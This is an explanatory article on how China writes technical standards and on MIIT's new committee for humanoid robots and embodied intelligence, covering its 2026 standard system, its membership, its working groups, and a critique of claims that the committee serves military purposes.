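# The HEIS standardization meeting of February 2026 and the bodies that write China's humanoid robot standards

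## How China makes technical standards, and where the HEIS meeting fits

On 28 February 2026, a technical committee of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) held the first annual meeting on Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence Standardization (HEIS) in Beijing. There it released the Humanoid Robot and Embodied Intelligence Standard System (2026 Edition), a plan of the standards that the field needs. The headline of CGTN's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026) is wrong because the document is a plan rather than a set of standards, and the committee that released it does not issue national standards.

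A humanoid robot is a machine shaped roughly like a person, with a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs, though some makers put the upper body on wheels. Embodied intelligence is AI that perceives and acts through a physical body. A four-legged inspection robot that learns to climb stairs has embodied intelligence but isn't a humanoid, while a humanoid that replays a fixed dance has little embodied intelligence. The Chinese government's 2024 plan for AI standards, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET as *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025), also separates the two, listing embodied AI under key technologies and intelligent robots under products and services.

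China had more than 140 humanoid robot makers and over 330 models by the ministry's count of January 2026, according to China Daily's *China introduces a standard framework for humanoid and embodied intelligence*. Without shared standards, one company's hand may not fit another company's arm, and two companies may mean different things by "payload".

### Five levels of standard

The Standardization Law governs how China makes technical standards. China's legislature revised it on 4 November 2017, and the revision took effect on 1 January 2018 (NPC Observer, *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*). The Seconded European Standardization Expert in China (SESEC), a European project that follows Chinese standards work, provides an English text in *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017). The law recognizes five levels of standards.

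| Level | Who issues it | Can it be mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| National | The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) for recommended standards; the State Council, or a body it authorizes, for mandatory ones | Yes |
| Sector (also "industry standard") | A ministry, for its own industry | No, barring special provision in other laws |
| Local | Provincial standardization authorities, and some cities with the province's approval | No |
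| Group (also "association standard") | Societies, trade associations and industry alliances | No |
| Enterprise | One company, or several together | No |

SAC operates within the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the market regulator, and the two issue announcements jointly. One of these, SAMR's *关于批准发布《船用外螺纹青铜截止阀》等323项推荐性国家标准和7项推荐性国家标准修改单的公告* (2026), approved 323 recommended national standards on 30 July 2026.

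SAMR's rules on national standards, the *国家标准管理办法* (2022), use the code GB for mandatory standards and GB/T for recommended ones. The code GB/Z marks guidance documents, which suit technology that is still developing.

Only a GB standard binds everyone. Firms may not make, sell, import or supply products that fail to meet one. Those that do face civil liability, penalties under the product quality and consumer laws, and prosecution if the breach amounts to a crime. The law allows mandatory standards only for health, the safety of life and property, national security, the environment and the basic needs of economic and social management. SAMR's rules on mandatory standards, *强制性国家标准管理办法* (2020), also require each one to have a department to supervise it and existing law under which officials can deal with violations. A mandatory standard for humanoid robots would therefore take more than agreement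 among engineers. SAC's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) lists the 29 mandatory projects that SAC approved in June 2026. They cover the security of AI agent applications, electric wheelchairs and a great deal of farm machinery, but none is on humanoid robots.

Recommended standards have some legal force too. The Standardization Law requires companies to disclose which standards they follow, and their products must meet those standards. A company that advertises a GB/T number is liable to its customers if its product does not meet that standard, even though adopting the standard was voluntary. SAMR's rules also encourage public buyers to apply recommended national standards in procurement.

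### Committees and their secretariats

Technical committees, standing groups of experts that each cover one field, write most of the standards. According to *如何申报国家级TC委员*, the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's guide for prospective members, a national committee has no legal personality, needs SAC's approval, and must have at least 25 members drawn from producers, traders, users, consumers and public-interest groups.

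Members have jobs elsewhere, so the committee's day-to-day work is run by a secretariat, which a host organization houses and pays for. Under the Second Institute of Oceanography's *全国海洋标准化技术委员会海洋调查技术与方法分技术委员会秘书处工作细则*, the working rules of a subcommittee on marine surveys, the host institute also nominates the secretary-general and assigns the junior staff. That probably gives a host more influence than its seats alone would. SAC's founding list for its mechanical energy storage committee, SAC/TC622, has 52 members, a chairman from China Southern Power Grid and a secretariat at that company's research institute.

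Ministries have committees as well. Under the Ministry of Transport's *交通运输行业专业标准化技术委员会管理办法*, that ministry's committees draft and review its sector standards, propose new projects, draw up the standard system for their field, and may work on national standards if entrusted with them. The ministry committee behind HEIS is MIIT/TC8 (TC08 in some documents), which MIIT founded in December 2025. The Chinese Institute of Electronics (CIE), a learned society, hosts its secretariat. SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* says the committee's main job is to write and revise sector standards.

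### From proposal to entry into force

SESEC's *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022) has the national procedure in English. A recommended standard goes through these steps:

1. Anyone may propose one, be it a ministry, a company, an association or a private citizen. The proposal can go to SAC, to the relevant ministry or straight to the technical committee.
2. If the assessment finds the standard necessary and feasible, the committee passes the proposal to the responsible ministry or industry association for a check. It then applies to SAC, with a first draft attached.
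3. A review institution assesses the application for SAC. SAC posts the planned project online for public comment, generally for at least 30 days.
4. SAC approves the project and issues a plan for it. From that day the committee generally has 18 months to hand in a finished text, and can get at most six more.
5. A working group drafts the standard, along with an explanatory document on its tests, its foreign counterparts and any serious disagreements.
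6. The draft goes out for public comment, generally for at least 60 days, and the committee deals with the replies.
7. The committee reviews the new draft at a meeting. In a field without a committee, a panel of at least 15 experts does this, and if the panel has to vote, the draft needs three quarters.
8. The ministry or association looks the text over, the review institution checks both procedure and content, and SAC approves, numbers and announces the standard.
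9. After a transition period the standard enters into force and any older version lapses.

Mandatory standards differ mainly in that the responsible ministry leads the work, applying for the project and organizing the drafting, comment and review. China also notifies the World Trade Organization of the draft, the time limit rises to 24 months, and the State Council or a body it authorizes approves the standard.

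The time limits were enforced less strictly in the past. According to SESEC's report on a notice from the end of 2024, an online system has automatically frozen overdue projects since January 2025, and the regulator can suspend new projects for a slow committee or abolish the committee. SESEC doubted that the change was entirely beneficial, because experts need time to reach consensus on hard questions and a deadline does not make the result more useful. That concern seems fair for robots, whose designs can change a good deal in 18 months.

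### What a standard system is

A standard system comes before all nine steps. It divides a field into categories and lists the standards that should be written. *国家智能制造标准体系建设指南（2024版）* (2025), a guide to smart manufacturing standards that MIIT and SAC issued in March 2025, is a typical example. It has three parts (common foundations, key technologies and applications by industry) and sets a target of more than 100 new or revised national and sector standards by 2026. Its priorities for machine tools and industrial robots include general technical requirements for industrial humanoid robots and dexterous hands. That entry doesn't specify any dimensions, loads or tests, so a maker of robot hands can learn from it only that a standard may be on the way.

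The release of a standard system therefore does not bind manufacturers. The system does not belong to any of the five levels in the law, has no standard number for a company to declare, and sets no requirement that a product could fail.

In *2025年第一批行业标准制修订计划* (2025), a list of new sector-standard projects, MIIT said that it uses the standard systems of the various industries as its guide, and it put projects from their key areas first among its priorities. Including a standard in one of these systems therefore improves a proposal's chances, but does not guarantee that anyone will write the standard.

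These plans also differ in official standing. Four government bodies signed the 2024 plan for AI standards: MIIT, SAC, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission. The system released at HEIS was the work of a committee and its partners, 120 research institutions, companies and users by the count in *China Releases Its First Humanoid Robot Standard System* (Tang, 2026). It therefore has less official authority than the 2024 plan, at least on paper.

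### A connector, from plan to standard

A standard system might list "interfaces for dexterous hands" under "limbs and components". A hypothetical robot maker in Shenzhen, whose robots' wrists end in six bolts and a plug of its own design, would not have to change anything on the day the system is published.

A maker of robot hands wants to stop building a different plug for every customer, so it proposes a sector standard for the connector. The proposal follows SAMR's rules on sector standards, the *行业标准管理办法* (2023). This procedure is shorter than the national one because MIIT controls nearly all of it. MIIT first checks whether a recommended national standard, or a project for one, already covers the connector, in which case it must refuse the proposal. It finds none and approves the project.

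A drafting group decides the bolt pattern, the order of the pins, the voltage and a test, such as 10,000 connections without a loose contact. The public has 30 days to comment on the draft. A rival complains that the voltage suits only one company's motors, and the group widens the range. Committee members who did not help draft the text then review it. MIIT approves the standard, gives it a number with the suffix "/T" for "recommended", and announces it. SAC only receives a copy for its files, within 60 days and before the standard takes effect.

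The Shenzhen firm may keep its old plug even after the standard is published. But if it declares that its wrists follow the standard, every wrist it sells has to match. A large customer could also require the standard in a purchase contract, which may well persuade the firm sooner than any official would.

The connector might later spread to hospital and farm robots, which fall under other ministries. Requirements that cross sectors do not belong in a sector standard, so a national committee could take the connector through the nine steps and SAC could issue it as a GB/T. Once the GB/T took effect, MIIT would have to withdraw its sector standard. A mandatory GB would be considered only if the connector put people at risk, for instance if a hand could fall off under load.

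### Ministry committee, national committee

MIIT/TC8 prepares sector standards, which MIIT approves, while national standards go through SAC. English-language reports on HEIS often blur this distinction, partly because "national" can also mean "for the whole country". Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) used the word in that loose sense, and CGTN then dropped "system" from its headline. Even a specialist source, SESEC's *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*, called the host of the meeting a "National Technical Committee", though a table in it correctly lists that committee's project on managing humanoid robots over their whole life cycle as a sector standard. A committee's prefix is a safer guide than the word "national", since SAC/TC marks a national committee and MIIT/TC marks one of the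 ministry's own.

MIIT also proposes national standards, through national committees, though it cannot publish a recommended national standard on its own authority. MIIT's *2025年第四批推荐性国家标准制修订计划* (2025), a draft list of recommended national projects, assigns a set of standards for connected cars to the national automotive committee. MIIT is also the responsible ministry for 21 of the 29 mandatory projects that SAC approved in June 2026.

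Under the rules on sector standards, ministries also should not create a new committee where an existing national one can meet the industry's needs. National committees already worked on robots and on AI when MIIT founded MIIT/TC8, so the ministry presumably judged them insufficient. It also had a target to meet, since *2025年工业和信息化标准工作要点* (2025), MIIT's standards agenda for that year, called for at least five new standards bodies in emerging and future industries.

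## 2023 to 2024: the ministry asks for standards and plans a committee

In late 2023 MIIT published a nine-page policy on humanoid robots, the *人形机器人创新发展指导意见* (2023), or Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots. Akin Gump's *Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots* (2023), a law firm page, dates the policy to 20 October. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots* (2023), an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, gives 2 November. One is probably the date on the document and the other the day MIIT released it.

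MIIT wanted China to have the beginnings of an innovation system for humanoid robots by 2025, with breakthroughs in their "brain" (the AI that perceives the surroundings and deals with people), "cerebellum" (the software that controls movement) and limbs. Complete machines were to reach an internationally advanced level and go into batch production. MIIT also wanted two or three companies with global influence and two or three industrial clusters. By 2027, it wanted a secure supply chain and an industry among the world's most advanced. The Chinese term for batch production (批量生产) covers any production in batches, and MIIT attached no number to it. Dang's *China says humanoid robots are new engine of growth* refers to it as "mass production by 2025".

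### What the ministry asked for

One paragraph of the guiding opinions deals with standards. In it, MIIT called for research on a standardization roadmap, a survey of the standards that the whole supply chain needs, and a standard system for the industry. The standards would then be written by level and category. MIIT named common foundations, system evaluation, safety and trustworthiness, and industry applications as the main directions, and it wanted faster work on national, sector and group standards. It also called for promotion and training to get companies to use the standards. Abroad, it wanted Chinese standards to "go out" and China to take an active part in writing international ones.

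The paragraph gives no deadline or number of standards and doesn't assign the work to anyone. MIIT could issue only the sector standards on its own authority, so in practice the opinions were a request to several bodies.

Other parts of the policy would be hard to carry out without standards. MIIT wanted a basic humanoid with two legs, two arms and two hands as a shared platform that companies could adapt for particular jobs. Sharing a platform is difficult if every maker's parts fit only its own robots. The ministry also asked for test methods with measurable indicators of intelligence, reliability and safety, and for standards on ethics.

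The request had a partial precedent. SESEC reports that on 22 August 2023 MIIT, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Energy Administration and SAC jointly issued the *新产业标准化领航工程实施方案（2023－2035年）*, available in English as SESEC's *Implementation Plan of Standardization for Emerging Industries (2023-2035)* (2023). The plan covers eight emerging industries and nine "future" ones, which include humanoid robots.

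The four bodies' August 2023 plan is more specific than the guiding opinions because it separates standards that committees could begin to write from those that needed preliminary research. Standards for terminology, the general structure of the body, social ethics, perception, navigation, decision-making and the control of groups of robots were ready for drafting. Most of the hardware, including drives, controllers, chips and power supplies, still needed preliminary research, as did safety, applications, and methods for grading and testing what a robot can do.

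The August plan also called for new standards committees in emerging fields when circumstances allowed. MIIT later cited that passage as one of the grounds for its planned Internet of Things committee. The passage would apply equally to humanoid robots.

Policy attention increased in January 2024, when seven government bodies, including MIIT, issued a document on future industries. CSET's translation, *Implementation Opinions of Seven Ministries* (2024), lists humanoid robots first among "iconic products". The document's goal of a hundred key standards by 2025 covered all future industries, and the fields it named for early standards research were the metaverse, brain-computer interfaces and quantum information.

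### The plan for a committee

In the autumn of 2024 MIIT proposed a committee of its own for humanoid robots. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on the establishment plan for the standardization technical committee* (2024) records that the ministry opened the plan for comment on 30 September, and Digital Policy Alert has the consultation closing on 6 November. The plan, *工业和信息化部人形机器人标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, is undated, so the dates rest on the tracker. It runs to two pages and gives the committee four tasks:

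1. Study what standards humanoid robots need, draw up a system of sector standards, and propose projects.
2. Write and revise sector standards on common foundations, safety, complete machines and key technologies, parts and components, and applications.
3. Prepare and write sector standards for particular uses: manufacturing, logistics, security patrols, disaster relief, dangerous work, service and entertainment, and health and elderly care at home.
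4. Promote the sector standards and train people to use them.

All four tasks concern sector standards, only one of the three kinds that the guiding opinions had called for. Press reports soon dropped this distinction. TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee* (2025), for instance, described the committee as in charge of "national standards".

The five subjects in the second task are also the five parts of MIIT's proposed standard system. The plan shows them in a diagram but does not list individual standards under them. The wrist connector from the earlier example would presumably have come under parts and components.

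MIIT intended to invite officials, heads of research institutes, or well-known academicians and other experts to serve as chair and vice-chairs. The ordinary members would be specialists from companies, research institutes and universities. CIE would host the secretariat.

Under the four-point work plan, the committee would begin by improving the roadmap and deciding which standards to write first. The text refers to earlier research, so someone had presumably started on the roadmap that the guiding opinions requested.

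Under the second point, the most urgent standards were to cover perception and decision-making, the ability to handle objects and carry out work, interfaces for core components, and simulation and testing. Testing had moved from preliminary research in the August 2023 plan to the most urgent group a year later. Preliminary research would now cover safety ethics and uses in factories, harsh environments and homes.

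Under the third point, the committee would propose certification methods as well as standards, and encourage companies to meet the standards in their research and production. Certification would matter more to manufacturers than the rest of the plan, because buyers can ask for a certificate even when the standard is voluntary. Under the fourth point, the committee would cooperate with other standards bodies in China and with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), so that Chinese standards for humanoid robots might spread abroad. None of the four points has a deadline or a numerical target.

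The plan also doesn't argue that China needed another committee, even though the rule is that ministries should not create one where an existing national committee can do the work. The Internet of Things plan has a section on this question. It counts 202 national standards and 98 sector standards, in force or in preparation, and states that there are too few sector standards. The humanoid plan contains only a promise of better communication with related organizations in China.

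Those organizations went ahead without MIIT's committee, which had not yet been founded in April 2025. That month, Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025) announced national standards projects on perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, and task execution. Several of these subjects were on the ministry's urgent list.

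### A jointly issued plan for AI standards

The committee plan does not mention embodied intelligence. The national guideline for AI standards already included that subject when MIIT consulted on the plan.

MIIT's Science and Technology Department alone issued the draft guideline, which was open for comment from 17 to 31 January 2024, according to CSET's translation of the draft. SAC, the internet regulator and the economic planning agency joined MIIT in issuing the final version, dated 5 June, according to CSET.

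The guideline sets numerical targets, unlike the committee plan. By 2026 China was to write more than 50 new national and sector standards for AI, involve over 1,000 companies in promoting and applying standards, and help develop at least 20 international standards. SAC's signature makes the target of 50 more credible because that target includes national standards.

Joint authorship added no detail about robots to the guideline. Embodied intelligence is the last of its twelve key technologies and gets one sentence, whose contents are the same in the draft and in MIIT's final Chinese text. The sentence calls for standards on multisensory interaction, autonomous learning of behaviour, simulation, knowledge-based reasoning, navigation, and groups of embodied systems. A separate entry on intelligent robots calls for standards on robot cognition and decision-making. Neither entry mentions humanoids.

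The larger changes from the draft to the final version were a new seventh part, on AI in manufacturing, and the removal of a goal that 60 percent of certain research projects should produce standards.

The guideline also called for standards committees in AI, and MIIT founded one in 2024. MIIT's plan placed the committee's secretariat at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry. The committee's stated tasks cover datasets, hardware, large models, operations and safety. Like those of the other committee, they do not mention embodied intelligence, although the guideline MIIT had co-signed described it as a key technology.

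### Embodied intelligence enters the name

The next public step came more than a year after the consultation ended, when MIIT published a proposed list of members on 24 November 2025. TechNode still called the body a committee for humanoid robots, as did *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem* (Cheung, 2025), an analysis dated 18 December. *The establishment of the Industrial and Information Technology Ministry's Committee on Standardization* (GMT8 Press, 2025) reports that the founding meeting took place on 26 December under the longer name "Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence". MIIT therefore seems to have added embodied intelligence in the month or so before the founding meeting.

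The committee's fields of work changed less than its name. The table compares the main directions of the 2023 opinions with the five parts of the 2024 plan and the six fields SESEC lists for the committee at its founding.

| Guiding opinions, 2023 | Committee plan, 2024 | Committee as founded |
|---|---|---|
| Common foundations | Common foundations | Foundation and commonality |
| Safety and trustworthiness | Safety | Safety and ethics |
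| System evaluation | No separate part | No separate field |
| Not named | Complete machines and key technologies | Complete systems and integration; key technologies |
| Not named | Parts and components | Components and subsystems |
| Industry applications | Applications | Application scenarios |

The six fields follow the 2024 scheme, except that they add ethics and split one part in two. None is specific to embodied intelligence. That subject appears more clearly in the committee's working groups and in the six-part system of February 2026, both of which treat "brain-inspired" intelligence and computing as a separate category. The committee's leadership also differs from MIIT's outline, because founders of two robot companies became vice-chairs.

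MIIT does not appear to have published a reason for the longer name. SESEC and GMT8 Press use the name without explaining it. Cheung notes that the committee followed the Communist Party's October 2025 recommendations for the next five-year plan, which made the technology a priority. The recommendations might explain why MIIT acted after a long pause, but Cheung was describing a committee for humanoid robots alone.

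The ministry most likely changed the name because the old one had become too narrow. Much of the AI in a humanoid can also run a four-legged robot or an arm on wheels, and a committee limited to humanoids would have had a weak claim to write standards for it. The ministry also had competition from SC42, the national subcommittee for AI standards, which had several projects on embodied intelligence under way, according to SESEC. In its article on the founding, SESEC speculates that the new committee will complicate the competition with SC42, though it does not suggest that the ministry chose the name for that purpose.

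## November and December 2025: the committee is founded

On 24 November 2025 MIIT published the names of 65 people for a committee on humanoid robot standards and asked the public for comments. It said "relevant organizations" had proposed the committee because the industry was growing and needed to be managed, according to *王兴兴、彭志辉，有新身份* (2025), a report by the Jiangsu newspaper Xinhua Daily.

The press was most interested in two of the proposed vice-chairs. Wang Xingxing, born in 1990, founded Unitree, which makes four-legged robots and humanoids. Peng Zhihui, born in 1993, joined Huawei through a recruitment scheme for exceptional young engineers and co-founded the humanoid maker AgiBot in February 2023.

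The committee that MIIT founded a month later had 76 members. The press reports identify only some of the original 65, so they can't be used to name the eleven additions. TechNode mentioned Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer ZTE, the carmaker XPeng and two universities, Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong. KrASIA's *China forms humanoid robot committee* added the robot makers UBTech and Leju, along with Xiaomi and Baidu. Cheung named fifteen members and their employers. Together these reports account for about 25 of the 65 seats. All the people and employers they name appear in the final membership, which is available in English as SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots*. There is therefore no sign that anyone lost a seat because of the public comments.

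### The meeting of 26 December

The inaugural meeting took place in Beijing on 26 December 2025. Zhitongcaijing (2025), a financial news service, carried an English version of the announcement. The speakers were Ke Jixin, a vice-minister of MIIT, and Xu Xiaolan, chair of CIE, the society that hosts the secretariat. Xie Shaofeng attended as the committee's chair, and an official from MIIT's science and technology department read out the decision to establish the committee.

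Two English versions of the announcement contain errors. Xu is also a vice-chair of the China Zhi Gong Party, one of the small parties that operate under Communist Party leadership. Zhitongcaijing's translation wrongly calls Xu a vice-chair of the Communist Party's Central Committee, which would be a far more powerful position. GMT8 Press names the right party but misnames the vice-minister as "Kang Jixin".

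The members held their first plenary session the same day. They approved a constitution, working rules for the secretariat and a procedure for writing and revising standards, and discussed what to do next. Officials from several provincial industry departments also attended.

Securities Times' *人形机器人产业迎利好* (2025) attributes the committee's founding to standards having fallen behind a fast-growing industry. As a result, basic interfaces differed from maker to maker, which raised the cost of working together, and the lack of rules for using the robots damaged the market's trust in them.

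The committee was to begin with a guide to the whole standard system and a few urgent standards. The newspaper's examples of urgent standards are perception through several senses, data collection, general technical requirements for complete robots, and general safety rules. MIIT's priorities had shifted somewhat since its 2024 plan for the committee, which did not mention data collection and left safety ethics to preliminary research. The 2024 plan treated interfaces for core components as urgent, but they are not among the newspaper's examples, even though mismatched interfaces were one of the two problems. The examples were not a complete list, so interfaces may well have remained a priority.

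### The people in charge

The committee has nine officers. The table gives their employers at the time of the founding.

| Post | Name | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Xie Shaofeng | MIIT, as chief engineer |
| Vice-chair and secretary-general | Liang Jing | CIE |
| Vice-chair | Wang Xingxing | Unitree |
| Vice-chair | Peng Zhihui | AgiBot |
| Vice-chair | Xiong Youjun | Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics |
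| Vice-chair | Jiang Lei | Humanoid Robots (Shanghai), the Shanghai innovation centre |
| Deputy secretary-general | Sun Chuanxing | China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) |
| Deputy secretary-general | Gong Huiqi | CAICT |
| Deputy secretary-general | Wang Min | Fifth Institute of Electronics, MIIT |

Some sources, including Cheung and China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will better regulate their use* (2026), call the same secretary-general Liang Liang. The name in Chinese is 梁靓, as printed in China Science Daily's *聚焦人形机器人与具身智能，这场会议在浙江召开* (2026), and the second character can be read as *jing* or *liang*. Liang is also a deputy secretary-general of CIE.

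Wang and Peng are the best-known officers, but they also have companies to run and probably have less say over the committee's daily work than Liang, who is responsible for it. Liang's three deputies all come from ministry institutes, and nobody in the secretariat's leadership comes from a company. Anyone who wants a project to move quickly would presumably talk to the secretariat first.

CESI also runs the secretariat of SC42, the national subcommittee for AI standards. SESEC describes Sun as the main liaison for SC42's working group on embodied intelligence. Sun therefore has a formal role in two bodies that may end up competing to write the same standards.

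The other two vice-chairs lead innovation centres, state-backed regional bodies that develop shared humanoid technology. SESEC calls them state-owned and sees their role as keeping the committee in line with national strategy. Cheung expects the centres to be able to turn standards quickly into purchasing rules, test programmes and large trials. That seems plausible, since a centre that tests robots for many companies can start using a new test method without waiting for each company to adopt it. The line between state and private vice-chairs isn't sharp, however, as Cheung links Xiong to UBTech, a robot company, as well as to the Beijing centre.

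Xie still chaired the committee in July 2026, but China Science Daily described Xie that month as head of the OpenAtom Foundation, which supports open-source software, and did not mention a ministry post. In a July speech, Xie argued for developing standards and open-source technology together.

### Six working groups

Most of the technical work takes place in working groups. The committee began with six:

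- WG1: general matters
- WG2: limbs and other parts
- WG3: brain-inspired AI and the computing behind it
- WG4: whole robots and systems
- WG5: uses
- WG6: safety

The wrist connector from the earlier example would belong to WG2. If it also had to carry data in a format that the robot's control software can read, WG3 or WG4 would have an interest in it too. The groups are divided by the parts of a robot and the stages of its development, so many standards will concern more than one group.

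SESEC identifies working-group leaders only for WG3, where CESI experts serve as co-chairs. WG3 deals with the AI that runs a robot, the subject closest to SC42's work.

The working groups also include organizations without a seat on the committee. E-surfing Digital Life, a smart-home subsidiary of China Telecom that employs none of the 76 committee members, has joined WG1, WG3, WG4 and WG5, according to an August 2026 company notice on China.com, *天翼数字生活公司入选工信部人形机器人与具身智能标准化技术委员会四大工作组成员单位* (2026). More organizations can therefore influence a draft than hold committee seats, though only committee members review the finished text.

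The committee added a seventh working group, on data, in July 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Nation sets standards to propel humanoid robot industry toward mass production*).

### Where the 76 members work

The table counts the members, including the officers, by their employers in SESEC's translated list. Innovation centres have a separate row.

| Employer | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary companies | 35 | 46% |
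| Universities | 14 | 18% |
| Other research bodies | 10 | 13% |
| MIIT institutes | 9 | 12% |
| Humanoid innovation centres | 5 | 7% |
| CIE | 2 | 3% |
| MIIT itself | 1 | 1% |
| Total | 76 | 100% |

Ordinary companies are the largest group on the committee, with 35 members, but not a majority. SESEC reports that more than half of the members come from enterprises, which is true only if the five innovation centres are included, bringing the total to 40, or 53 percent. The centres can be called enterprises, since several have "Co., Ltd." in their names, but they exist to carry out a public task with public backing, and readers are likely to take "enterprises" to mean companies like Unitree or Huawei.

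A few other employers are hard to classify. The 43rd Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), for example, belongs to a state-owned company, but the table counts it as a research body because it does research. Counting it as an ordinary company would bring that group to 36 members, still less than half.

About two thirds of the 35 companies make robots or their parts. Besides Unitree and AgiBot, they include UBTech, Galbot, Fourier, Leju, and the industrial robot maker SIASUN. Inspire-Robots makes robot hands, and PaXini makes touch sensors. The rest are mostly large firms from other industries, such as Baidu, Huawei, the online retailer JD.com, and the carmakers Chery and XPeng.

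Some of these large firms are potential customers for humanoids. China Southern Power Grid and the appliance makers Haier and Hisense each have a member on the committee, which may affect its choice of projects. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (2026) reports that in June 2026 MIIT asked for comments on proposed sector standards, including some for humanoid robots in electrical substations and appliance factories. Both subjects are close to these companies' business, but that doesn't prove that the companies proposed them.

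CIE, CESI, CAICT and the Fifth Institute are the only organizations with two members each; every company has one. Companies hold more seats overall, but the ministry, its institutes and CIE hold five of the nine officers' posts with 12 of the 76 seats. The number of company seats is therefore a poor guide to who controls the agenda.

### No foreign-owned members

SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China, points out that all the companies on the committee are Chinese-owned. China's Foreign Investment Law promises foreign-invested companies equal participation in standards work, but it doesn't guarantee them a seat on any particular committee.

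A foreign robot maker without a committee seat can still comment on a draft during the public consultation, but by then the drafting group has usually settled the main choices, such as which voltage or data format to use. Joining a working group would give the company an earlier say. E-surfing Digital Life joined one without a committee seat, but it is a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned operator, so its admission is weak evidence of how the committee would treat a foreign applicant.

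MIIT does not appear to have explained why foreign companies are absent. China has a large humanoid industry of its own, and MIIT may simply have chosen companies it already knew. It may also have left foreign companies out deliberately, because the 2023 guiding opinions called for a secure supply chain and Chinese standards that would "go out" into the world. Either way, foreign companies that sell robots or parts in China may have to adapt to standards that their competitors wrote.

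### Does the committee serve the military?

Cheung, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a research organization in Washington, sees a military purpose in the membership. The article appeared on 18 December 2025, eight days before the inaugural meeting, and relies on the proposed list of 65. Cheung argues that the committee serves military-civil fusion, China's policy of having civilian and defence industries share technology, people and facilities. In Cheung's view, Beijing wants humanoid robots that suit both civilian and military use, under central control and in line with the modernization plans of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

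The evidence consists mainly of twelve members and their employers:

- **Defence research.** Fan Chang comes from CETC's 43rd Research Institute. CETC supplies the PLA with electronic warfare and command systems, and the institute has worked on military aerospace programmes.
- **Universities.** Beihang University, the Beijing Institute of Technology and the Nanjing University of Science and Technology belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group with close ties to weapons research. A fourth, the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, is outside the group but has worked on military drones.
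- **Emergency management.** Han Zhenfeng works at a disaster research institute. Robots that can clear rubble or operate with poor communications could also support soldiers in a city.
- **Cryptography and security.** Zhu Hao's employer, the China Academy of Industrial Internet, also serves as MIIT's research centre for applied cryptography. Li Wei works at a national centre for industrial information security.
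- **Companies under US restrictions.** SenseTime, Huawei, ZTE and China Mobile each have a member.

Cheung infers from the presence of the defence institute and the universities that military needs will probably influence the standards, for instance through requirements for secure communications or resistance to electromagnetic interference. Cheung also infers from Zhu's seat that Chinese humanoids will have to use Chinese cryptography, which might give the authorities access to the robots and would make them harder to connect to foreign systems. Cheung concludes that the committee is "a strategic coordination mechanism, not a neutral technical forum".

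The main weakness of the argument is that its evidence for future rules is a list of names. The committee had not yet met or written a standard. A member's employer may be a clue to what that member knows and whom they might speak for, but not to what they will ask for or whether the other members will agree. None of the twelve is an officer, and even if all twelve wanted military requirements, they would need support from robot makers, who would have to pay for the extra hardware.

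Many of the appointments also have simpler explanations. MIIT supervises the Seven Sons universities, so it was likely to invite their robotics specialists. One of them, Beihang's Wei Hongxing, is a professor of mechanical engineering and automation who joined a panel on safety and ethics at the committee's July 2026 meeting. The final membership includes a fourth Seven Sons university, the Harbin Institute of Technology, which Cheung does not mention. It may have been one of the eleven additions. The institute is also one of China's best-known centres of robotics research, so either explanation could account for its seat.

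The emergency-management evidence is even weaker. Cheung presents Han's employer as part of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, but the institute belongs to the Ministry of Emergency Management, a civilian ministry under the State Council. The 2024 plan had already listed disaster relief among the uses for which the committee would write standards, and a disaster research institute is an obvious place to find that expertise.

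The company seats are weak evidence about military requirements. US restrictions are based on what Washington believes about a company's past conduct or its ties to the state, not on what the company wants from a robot standard. Huawei's member, You Fang, heads its standardization department and had already joined MIIT's AI standards committee, according to TechNode (2024), so the appointment looks routine for a large technology company. Zhu leads an institute for technical standardization at the China Academy of Industrial Internet, so the ministry may have wanted Zhu as much for experience with standards as for any knowledge of cryptography.

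Fan's seat is harder to dismiss as evidence. CETC is a defence group, and its institute has direct experience of military programmes. The institute also makes microelectronic circuits, which robots need, but MIIT could have found a civilian supplier. Still, one seat out of 76 is weak evidence of the whole committee's purpose.

Cheung calls the humanoid committee's size unusual, but MIIT's committee on pilot-scale manufacturing has 80 members, according to GMT8 Press' *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has decided to establish* (2025). MIIT's AI committee is smaller, with 41. The more important comparison is with the national committee for information technology, where the military is openly represented. Its vice-chairs include officials from the Central Military Commission's equipment department and from the agency that regulates the defence industry, according to SESEC's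 *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026). The humanoid committee has no such member, although there was a precedent for including one if the PLA had wanted a formal voice. The same precedent makes military participation in Chinese standards work plausible, so Cheung is right to look for it.

The committee's stated purpose is civilian. In the China Daily interview, Liang and Jiang Lei said that common specifications would make it cheaper for companies to work together and prevent duplicated research. They considered safety standards the most urgent, including rules on when a robot may decide for itself and when a human should intervene. They envisioned robots doing dirty, dangerous and difficult jobs that people do not want. An official account would be unlikely to mention a military aim, so these statements alone cannot rule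 one out.

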